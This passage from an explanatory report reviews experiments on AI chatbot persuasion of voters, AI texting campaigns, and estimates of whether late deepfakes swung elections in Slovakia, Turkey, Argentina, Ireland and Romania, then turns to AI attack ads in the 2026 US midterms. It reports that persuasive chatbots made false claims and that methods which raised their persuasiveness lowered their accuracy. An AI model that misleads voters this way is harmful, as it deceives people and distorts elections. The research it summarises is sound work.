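| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 |

Each gap is the combined effect of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so one chatbot accounts for about half of it. In the United States that is roughly 1.4 points, close to the 1.2-point effect of an average campaign ad in the 2016 experiments. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) gives a larger figure, reporting that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, about four times the effect of an average ad. That figure covers only people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate,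 and they had the most room to move. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect".

The Canadian and Polish effects are large. One likely reason they exceed the American effect is that Americans had held firm opinions of Trump for years, while Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland were new to electoral politics. The effect was larger still in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, the chatbots arguing for and against the measure left their audiences 22.7 points apart. Ordinary campaigning also seems to work better on ballot measures than in general elections.

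The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot than after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. The equivalent gaps in Canada and Poland ranged from 6 to 10 points.

The evidence on turnout is weaker. In the United States, people who talked to a chatbot supporting their preferred candidate rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher than people who talked to one supporting the opponent. Most of this difference came from people who weren't already certain they would vote. Neither chatbot measurably discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. In Canada the conversations had no clear effect on intentions to vote, and in Poland only one of the two chatbots had one.

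More than a month later, Lin and colleagues questioned the Americans again. Their planned analysis tested whether people who showed larger shifts immediately after the conversation were still further from their starting point, and it suggested that about a third of the shift had lasted. This method can find a lasting effect where there is none, because someone who answers the first question carelessly and the next two carefully will appear to have been persuaded for good. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, an estimated 26% of the gap in candidate preference remained, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

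The chatbots also made false claims. The researchers had another AI model score each message's accuracy from 0 to 100. Their estimates imply that opening messages averaged about 88 for the pro-Harris chatbot and 53 for the pro-Trump one, though the gap narrowed as conversations went on. Twelve other models showed a similar imbalance. In a separate test on news articles, the scoring model's ratings agreed with professional fact-checkers' ratings more closely than the fact-checkers' ratings agreed with one another.

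### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 AI models in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. The models argued about 707 political issues rather than candidates, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

Two of these experiments compared a conversation with a fixed message by having some participants read a 200-word argument by an AI model and others talk to the same model. Conversation changed opinions by 2.9 points (41%) more than the written argument with one model and by 3.6 points (52%) more with another, so the short text had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Nine minutes of conversation also contains far more information than 200 words, which may explain the difference as well as the back-and-forth does. *Testing theories of political persuasion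 using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Making models larger helped less than training them to persuade. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points to its effect, while two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because their developer had trained them differently. In one technique, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A prankster or foreign state therefore doesn't need access to the most advanced models.

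Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that combining all the methods would change opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

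### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing took more effort than telling a researcher they agreed, because participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In one experiment, people who had talked to an AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to one about a neutral subject. In a second, the difference was 19.7 points.

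The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Factual argument was among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of eight strategies. A chatbot that could mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. Studies that measure only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to which chatbots would affect behaviour.

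Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did. If the same holds for elections, conversational AI might be more useful for getting a candidate's supporters to vote than for winning over opponents.

Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, though, and usually happens days or weeks after the conversation. One of the experiments also gave participants a more tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

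### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI models and several groups of people were in text conversations about British policy issues. The groups included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how much each group changed opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much more the AI changed them.

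| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

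At a normal speaking pace, 294 words take about two minutes, and few people on a phone call would listen that long without interrupting. An AI caller would probably lose most of its advantage over a skilled human, as would a chatbot that sends short texts. The AI caller could still argue about as well as an elite debater, with thousands of voters at once.

The AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

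These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the 2025 study of what makes models persuasive, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

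### How a large effect per conversation shrinks

Most voters probably ignore the text or hang up on the caller. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos' system to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate Chris Taylor. The group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

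Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another AI texting company, gave NPR similar figures of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. NPR also reports that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which implies that 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. These figures come from organisations that sell or use the technology and would like it to look popular, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

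The two estimates below are for a hypothetical campaign that texts 1,000,000 voters. The first uses a gain of two votes per 100 conversations, roughly one chatbot's effect on stated vote choice in the American experiment. The second uses ten votes per 100, which is generous because it is about the full difference between the effects of opposing chatbots in Canada.

| Share of voters who converse | Votes gained at 2 per 100 conversations | Votes gained at 10 per 100 conversations |
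|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the experiments | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 5%, the low end of the reply rates NPR reports | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1%, as in Wisconsin | 200 | 1,000 |

If the conversations took place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted, the gains in the bottom row would fall to about 70 and 330 votes. A million ordinary recorded calls would add about 1,130 votes by Green and Gerber's pooled estimate, though its uncertainty range includes zero. An AI that talks to 1% of voters may therefore add no more votes than a recording that far more voters hear.

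The people who reply may also differ from the people in the experiments. If most are already supporters, the chatbot can change few votes, but it might persuade some of them to turn out. Others may reply only to tell the campaign to stop texting.

No comparable figures seem to exist for AI phone calls. About 31% of the people targeted by Governor Perry's recorded call in Texas picked up, a far higher share than reply to AI texts, but picking up a phone is very different from discussing politics with a machine for several minutes.

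Low reply rates matter less when voters start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them to ask about politics. The companies that build these chatbots don't normally instruct them to favour a candidate. If they did, they could have more influence than any campaign, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

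### How voters react to AI outreach

Campaigns may also lose support by using AI to contact voters. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign in the description used a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

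In both countries, people considered contact from an AI less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. AI contact did not consistently reduce people's stated willingness to take part. People disapproved of openly persuasive contact to a similar degree whether it came from a human or an AI.

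These were reactions to a description, so they don't show how many votes a campaign would lose. But in the example above, 10,000 conversations gained as few as 200 votes, while 990,000 people received a text and had no conversation. If the text turned about one in 5,000 of them against the candidate, that would be enough to cancel the gain. Ordinary campaign texts annoy people too, so only the extra annoyance caused by AI counts against using it.

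How researchers introduced the chatbots may have made them more persuasive than a campaign's chatbot would be. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. However, the researchers also told the American participants that it was "neutral and non-judgemental". A voter is unlikely to believe that about a campaign's chatbot, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who thought a chatbot was politically biased were harder to persuade.

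Warnings also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with about 3,200 Americans in total, in which a short warning reduced a persuasive chatbot's effect by about 46%. By contrast, research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Voters may need to know what a chatbot is meant to do, not only that it is AI. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR, but this disclosure alone may not protect voters much.

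### The missing field trial

None of these experiments used official records to check whether participants voted. Studies of ordinary campaign texts have, and Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes a small increase in turnout. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* found that people in Rhode Island and Ohio who received texts were about one percentage point more likely to update their voter registration. A text can therefore have a small effect even if nobody replies, so a test of conversational AI would have to separate that effect from the effect of the conversation.

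The Wisconsin campaign does not provide such a test. Taylor won easily, and the figures Defend Our Courts released do not compare recipients with similar voters who received no text.

Texting a random half of a list and comparing turnout between the halves would also be impractical. If 1% of the people texted have a conversation, and it makes them ten percentage points more likely to vote, turnout in the texted half rises by only 0.1 points. Detecting that reliably would take about four million people in each half.

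A campaign could learn much more by randomising people after they reply. If 10,000 people replied, the AI could talk to half of them while the rest got a fixed answer. Researchers could then look up who voted. That trial could reliably detect a turnout difference of about three percentage points, and the texting companies already have the phone numbers and replies needed to run it.

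## Whether a late fake has decided a close election

Nobody has shown that a late deepfake decided an election. In the most cited cases, the fake's known audience was usually too small to explain the margin, the fake did not use AI, or nobody measured its effect. But some elections are so close that a fake could change the winner through an effect too small for researchers to detect.

### How small an effect could reverse a result

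In November 2024, the Democrat Adam Gray won California's 13th congressional district by 187 votes out of about 211,000. If 94 of his voters had switched to his Republican opponent, he would have lost by one vote.

The table uses this calculation to show how many voters a fake would have had to reach to change the result of two presidential contests. The rate of one switched vote per 100 people reached is an assumption, and a generous one for a political message. One per 800 is the average that Kalla and Broockman found for campaigning in the last two months of a general election.

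| Contest | Winning margin | Switches needed | Audience needed at 1 switch per 100 | Audience needed at 1 switch per 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 13th district, 2024 | 187 | 94 | 9,400 (4% of votes cast) | 75,200 (36%) |
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 269 | 26,900 (0.5%) | 215,200 (4%) |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 11,779 | 5,890 | 589,000 (12%) | 4,712,000 (94%) |

Of the three, Florida would have needed the smallest share of votes to change for the result to be reversed, because almost six million people voted there. Georgia's 2020 result was also very close, but a message of ordinary persuasiveness would have had to reach nearly every voter to reverse it.

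A fake that keeps people at home has to affect twice as many voters as one that switches votes, or 188 in the California district. At three lost votes per thousand calls, the lower estimate for the fake Biden call, that would take about 63,000 robocalls, all to Gray's supporters. He had fewer than 106,000 supporters, and no caller could identify them all accurately.

### Why nobody would notice

Suppose researchers could run the ideal experiment, sending a fake to a random half of a group and then checking who voted. If turnout is about 50%, the chance variation in the gap between the halves has a standard error of √(0.5/n), where n is the number of people in each half. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of 0.3 percentage points, that gives

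n = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.003)² ≈ 436,000

The experiment would therefore need roughly 440,000 people in each half, for a total of about four times the number who voted in the California race.

With only 211,000 people, the experiment could reliably detect a turnout difference of at least about 0.6 points. But if the fake went to half of them and kept 188 at home, the difference would be less than 0.2 points, so the experiment would usually miss an effect large enough to change who won the seat.

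The task is even harder after a real election, because nobody chose at random who was exposed to the fake. Opinion polls are also too imprecise to help much, since the California margin was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The calm of 2024 therefore neither proves that no fake has ever changed an outcome nor provides evidence that one has. In a race decided by 187 votes, a fake might have changed the winner by switching 100 votes, but it might also have switched none, or annoyed enough people to help its target.

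A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right. If late fakes appeared in 1,000 contests and each reduced its target's margin by 0.2 points, they would change the winner only where the target would otherwise have won by less than 0.2 points. If the targets' margins would otherwise have been spread evenly from a 20-point defeat to a 20-point victory, the fakes would change the winner in five contests, but nobody could identify which five.

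The best-known cases are not of this kind. Their margins were much wider, so simple arithmetic can say more about them.

### Slovakia, 2023

The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) says in its subtitle that a digitally altered video "swung" Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never happened. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, led by the former prime minister Robert Fico, who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine.

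Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the recording spread on 28 September. Someone created the video file, which combined the audio with still pictures and subtitles, shortly after 10 a.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel at 12:05 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 3 p.m. The police published a warning about AI fakes an hour later, and the news agency AFP published a debunking shortly before 10 p.m. Slovakia restricts media discussion of the election in the last two days of a campaign, which may have limited how far these corrections spread.

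The video had more than 100,000 views on Facebook, 30,000 from one viral post on Instagram and 13,000 on Harabin's channel, or about 143,000 together. It also spread on TikTok, on YouTube and by chain email, where its audience is unknown.

Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by almost 148,000 votes, or five percentage points. To produce that whole lead by switching voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the fake would have had to switch about 74,000 people, more than one for every two counted views. To produce it by keeping Šimečka's supporters at home, the fake would have had to keep almost 148,000 of them from voting, more than the number of counted views. Even if the true audience was ten times larger, the fake would have had to produce one direct switch for every 19 views.

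#### What the polls showed

The belief that the fake caused an upset rests largely on polls, but Smer led four of the last six polls before the recording appeared, and Progressive Slovakia led the other two by only 0.3 points. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) criticise that belief in *Beyond the deepfake hype* but still describe Šimečka as having led in the polls. Deloy (2023) wrote in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia* that Smer had won as the polls forecast, though by more than expected.

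The table compares the average of those six polls with the result.

| Party | Average of last six polls (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smer | 19.7 | 23.0 |
| Progressive Slovakia | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Hlas (a moderate party that split from Smer) | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| Republika (radical right) | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Sme Rodina (in the previous government) | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| SNS (nationalist) | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The fake targeted Šimečka, but his party did about as well as it had polled. Smer did better than expected, while Republika and Sme Rodina did worse. One likely reason is that voters left small parties that might miss the 5% needed to enter parliament and moved to a bigger party with similar views. A recording of Šimečka apparently plotting fraud might have encouraged some of them to unite behind Smer, which is probably the strongest argument that the fake mattered. Yet even if the polls were exactly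 right and the fake caused all the late movement, Smer would still have come first without it, though perhaps with different coalition partners.

The pre-election polls were probably not exactly right. Two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead on election day, by at most 23.5% to 21.9%. Their respondents had already voted, so a late change of mind can't explain the error. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. If the pre-election polls had the same problem, part of Smer's apparent surge was support it already had.

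#### Whether it brought voters out, or decided the coalition

The fake could have helped Smer without taking votes from Šimečka, by angering people who might not otherwise have voted. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that it played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because data were lacking. *Return of Illiberalism*, a study of the result, gives the idea some support. It suggests that fewer liberals may have voted and that Smer's voters may have been more mobilised, although it does not attribute this to the fake.

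*Mobile Voters* (Gyárfášová, Hlatky and Slosiarik, 2024) reports, from an exit poll of 19,945 voters, that 8% of Smer's voters in 2023, or about 54,000 people, had skipped the 2020 election but had voted before that. Even if the fake alone had mobilised all of them, Smer would still have finished more than 90,000 votes ahead without their votes. The estimate is approximate because the exit poll may have missed some Smer voters, as its headline figures did.

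Gyárfášová and colleagues also give a much simpler explanation for the result. Early in 2023 only 14% of Slovaks trusted the government, which had collapsed after months of infighting. The parties that had formed it fell from 45.3% of the vote in 2020 to 17.4%. Many of their former supporters moved to Smer and Hlas, and most of Smer's other voters had voted for it before.

Smer finished first but needed coalition partners to govern. Fico formed a coalition with Hlas and SNS that had 79 of the 150 seats, three more than a majority required. SNS had cleared the 5% threshold by about 18,600 votes. If it had fallen short, Smer and Hlas would have had roughly 73 seats and no majority. SNS's margin was the most fragile part of the result because it was far smaller than Smer's lead.

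Even so, the fake would have had to win SNS one vote for every eight counted views, and there is no obvious reason why a recording of Šimečka would lead voters to choose SNS in particular. SNS's result also matched the polls almost exactly.

De Nadal and Jančárik don't conclude that the fake was harmless. They point out that Telegram and private messages hide much of what people share, that well-known politicians spread the recording, and that over half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election manipulation. Those beliefs made the fake easier to accept, but they also mean that many people heard something they already thought.

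### Turkey, 2023

The day after the first round of Turkey's presidential election in May 2023, Meyer (2023) predicted in *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble* that historians would remember the vote for its "tech-powered disinformation". The case's reputation rests mostly on two incidents, neither of which is a confirmed deepfake.

On 7 May, a week before the first round, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a rally a video in which his main rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, seemed to share a campaign advert with a commander of the PKK, a banned Kurdish militant group. *Fact check* (Ünker and Sparrow, 2023) found that the video combined two genuine clips and did not appear to be a deepfake. It was a cheapfake, which any video editor could have made decades ago. When an interviewer asked about it, Erdoğan said it did not matter whether the footage was manipulated.

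This video reached a far larger audience than the Slovak recording did. Cyprus Mail's *Doctored video fuels tensions in Turkey's close election race* (2023) reported that hundreds of thousands of people attended the rally. Banet's *Disinformation adds dark note pivotal Turkish election* (2023) reported that television also carried the rally live. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *With traditional media in the tank for Erdogan* reports that the video became one of Google's top suggestions for searches of Kılıçdaroğlu's name.

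Polls had shown Kılıçdaroğlu ahead. No candidate won a majority in the first round, and Erdoğan won the runoff on 28 May by 52.16% to 47.84%. The video could have decided the runoff only if it switched about one in 23 of the people who would otherwise have voted for Kılıçdaroğlu to Erdoğan. Because the video had such a large audience, that is much less far-fetched than the equivalent shift in Slovakia.

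But the video was only one part of a long campaign to associate the opposition with terrorism. DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election* (2023) describes speeches, pro-government news reports, forged leaflets and edited adverts that made the same accusation. Voters who believed the accusation could have heard it from any of these. Erdoğan also had most of the traditional media on his side. Nobody can separate the effect of the 14-second video from the effects of the wider campaign and this media support, and whatever effect the video had did not depend on AI.

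The other incident involved Muharrem İnce, a minor candidate who withdrew three days before the first round. An anonymous account had posted what it said were sex tapes of him. İnce denied making any such tapes and said his support had fallen after they appeared. Kılıçdaroğlu blamed Russia for "deep fakes" without offering evidence. DFRLab reported that nobody had verified whether the tapes were authentic.

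The tapes may well have helped push İnce out of the race, which would be a clear political effect, but his withdrawal probably didn't help Erdoğan. İnce had been competing for opposition votes, and DW's *Turkey election candidate drops out, putting Erdogan at risk* (2023) predicted that his withdrawal would help Kılıçdaroğlu. A poll published that day gave İnce 2.2%, and he still received 0.43% because officials had already printed ballots with his name on them. Other candidates could therefore gain at most a couple of points from his withdrawal. Even if he had stayed in, he would have had too little support to reach the runoff.

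### False withdrawals in Buenos Aires and Ireland, 2025

A fake announcement that a candidate has quit should be one of the more effective late fakes, because it can work even on the candidate's most loyal supporters. Someone tried this in Buenos Aires on the eve of the city's legislative election of 18 May 2025.

In a video on X, an AI copy of former president Mauricio Macri said his party, PRO, was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. It told voters to back Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. PRO's representatives complained at 10.57 that night, according to the Tribunal Electoral's ruling in *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), and the tribunal ordered X to remove the posts they had identified.

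Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls* reported that Macri called the video an attempt at electoral fraud. He blamed Milei's party. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) described a low-quality clip shared by pro-Milei accounts, but Euronews (2025) reported that its origin remained unclear.

Adorni won with 30.13%, ahead of Leandro Santoro of the centre-left on 27.34% and Lospennato on 15.93%, according to MercoPress' *Buenos Aires City ruling party dealt major blow by Milei's LLA* (2025). His lead over Santoro was therefore 2.79 points. A voter who moved from Lospennato to Adorni added only one vote to that lead, because Santoro's total did not change.

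To have put Adorni in first place, the fake would have had to move 2.79% of all voters from Lospennato to him overnight. That is about one in seven of her voters, since she would otherwise have had 18.72%. To have cost her second place, it would have had to move about three in ten of them.

One in seven is a lot for a crude video that appeared hours before the polls opened. But the video had advantages that the Slovak recording lacked. In it, a leader PRO's voters trusted appeared to tell them to back a party with fairly similar policies, and some of them may already have been considering Adorni. A smaller effect is quite plausible and could have escaped notice. PRO's defeat also has an obvious rival explanation, which is that Milei was president, had a large following on the right, and had put his own spokesman at the top of the list.

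Even if the fake did put Adorni first, it would not have given him control of the city. Voters were electing half of the city's legislature by proportional representation, so a shift of two or three points could have moved about one seat. The main effect would have been symbolic, because both parties treated the contest as a test of who led the Argentine right.

The fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly in Ireland that October used the same trick. Connolly won by about 489,000 votes, more than sixteen times the bulletin's nearly 30,000 views. Even if every view came from a different supporter who then stayed home, she still won easily without their votes.

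Lospennato lost and Connolly won, but neither result shows whether the fake worked. People remember the cases in which the target lost, but a list of "elections swung by deepfakes" that leaves out candidates like Connolly will make late fakes look more powerful than they are.

### A mayor's race in Louisiana

Candidates sometimes blame a fake for their defeat. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who said that a deepfake ad was one of the reasons he lost. The candidate was Adrian Perkins, who ran for re-election as mayor of Shreveport in 2022. A rival political group had aired a satirical ad that put his face on an actor and showed him as a schoolboy being scolded by a headteacher for his record on crime and jobs.

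Perkins failed to reach the runoff. His explanation deserves some weight because local candidates often have little money to answer an attack. But a defeated candidate can't observe why people voted as they did, and may be more comfortable blaming an opponent's trick than his own record.

The ad also made its criticisms openly, in a scene that few viewers could have mistaken for real footage. If Perkins lost votes because of the ad, the reason may have been the criticism or the ridicule, and an ordinary attack ad with a lookalike might have been just as effective. Blaming the deepfake in particular would require knowing how voters would have reacted to the same script without his face.

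### Romania's annulled election

People sometimes list Romania's 2024 presidential election among those that AI decided, because Romania is the only country where a court has annulled a national result over online manipulation. The little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu came first in the first round on 24 November, with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff.

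The court relied on declassified intelligence reports, which described both coordinated accounts that promoted Georgescu on TikTok and influencers who were paid but did not label their posts as campaign material. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court concluded that the campaign had manipulated voters, denied the other candidates equal treatment and broken the rules on funding. Its ruling refers to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence but is not based on any particular deepfake. The videos that made Georgescu famous were mostly real footage of him giving his own opinions.

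The court also did not estimate how many votes the campaign had moved. It treated the unfairness of the contest as enough to annul the election, whereas the Canadian judge who ruled on the 2011 robocalls found fraud but let the results stand. The annulment is therefore evidence of what a court considered unlawful, but it provides little evidence of how much the TikTok campaign changed people's votes.

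In Romania, Elena Lasconi took second place, and with it a place in the runoff, by only 2,740 votes out of more than nine million. Almost any small influence could have changed who faced Georgescu. He led her by more than 300,000 votes, and voters still wanted a candidate like him after he was removed. When Romania held the election again in May 2025 without him, another nationalist, George Simion, won about 41% in the first round before losing the runoff.

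## AI-made attack ads in the 2026 US midterm elections

The Slovak recording and the fake withdrawals of 2025 reached voters mostly because people shared them. In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads that ran on television, streaming services and social media, so the ads could reach large audiences without going viral. Most of that money supported Republicans, who then lost heavily, and NPR concluded that the ads had not swayed voters. That may be true, but the election results can't show it, and nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how these ads affected votes.

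### How much campaigns spent

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American political advertising, published the first count in May 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). The group updated the count in September, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and again in October, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

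| Count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported that campaigns had spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, and that 90% of the ads were Republican. The Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign.

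Much of this growth must be real, because 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the beginning of April. But some of it is probably due to better searching. In May the project's coders had only just started checking ads for signs of AI, so they may have found some of the older ones later. The project also described its AI count as new in 2026, so its 2024 figure may have missed more ads.

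All the counts are minimums. The researchers look for AI disclaimers, news reports about AI ads, and footage that looks synthetic, but no federal law requires a disclaimer, and AI often leaves no visible trace. They miss subtle uses of AI, though Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said they could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

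Ads with a disclaimer are easier to find, so the true share of ads without one is probably higher than October's 73%. The fall in disclosure from 48% to 27% may also be partly due to coders getting better at spotting unlabelled ads. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so average spending was about 60% higher on an unlabelled ad than on a labelled one.

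Many of the unlabelled ads were probably legal. Greenwood reports that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. But according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, most state laws apply only when an ad shows a candidate doing or saying something they didn't, and many apply only if the ad is meant to harm a candidate. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, used AI to portray himself as Batman, which doesn't seem meant to harm anyone.

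The totals also include much more than deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an ad counts if AI supplied a shot of a handshake that would otherwise have come from a stock library. Other ads are obviously unreal. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes one in which Steve Hilton, who lost the race for governor of California, appears as a gladiator. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'* (Shuham, 2026) describes a more lifelike ad, in which a synthetic Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, plays a party guest who won't go home.

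The dollar figures estimate what sponsors paid to run the ads, not to make them. By October, sponsors had spent an estimated average of more than $600,000 per ad. Political strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that AI video saves time and money, but lower production costs make little difference to the budget of a campaign that can spend that much on distribution. The savings matter more in local races, where a candidate might otherwise be unable to afford a video.

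AI-made ads were still a small part of the advertising that voters saw. Spending on Senate races alone approached $500 million between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). That is more than three times the spending the researchers had traced to AI ads in all races by 11 October.

### Why most of the ads were Republican

By October, Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of spending on AI ads. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Fortune that Republicans had a more favourable view of AI, partly because Donald Trump and other party leaders supported it, so their campaigns had less to fear from their own voters. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had helped make the practice seem normal.

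Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A training group for Democratic candidates advised against making fake videos of opponents, Shuham (2026) reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. Democrats did use AI for work that voters don't see, such as drafting fundraising emails.

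The gap between the parties is therefore probably much smaller for AI use in general than for AI ads. A study of earlier campaigns supports this. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and ran them through AI detectors. After adjusting for office, funding and other characteristics, they found only about 5% more AI content among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap between incumbents and challengers was larger, with incumbents using about 20% less.

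The detectors flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images. The figure for images is very uncertain. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures from an earlier study, it missed about a third of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of real campaign images, since it flagged only 6.1% of all the candidates' images, but the test doesn't show how much smaller.

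Detectable AI content rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. This trend is more reliable than the estimated amount of AI content in any one year, as long as the detectors' error rates stayed about the same.

Candidates almost never said they had used AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 X posts with images that a detector had flagged as AI-generated and found no disclosure on any of them, although some of the images may have been real. Only one campaign website mentioned AI-generated content. In expense reports, 129 candidates listed payments for AI tools, but most had bought software for outreach or logistics, and only four had paid for tools that could make images or graphics.

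Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content did not use measurably less AI overall. Federal candidates in those states used slightly less, but Gueorguieva and colleagues say this doesn't show that the laws caused the difference.

### The fake James Talarico

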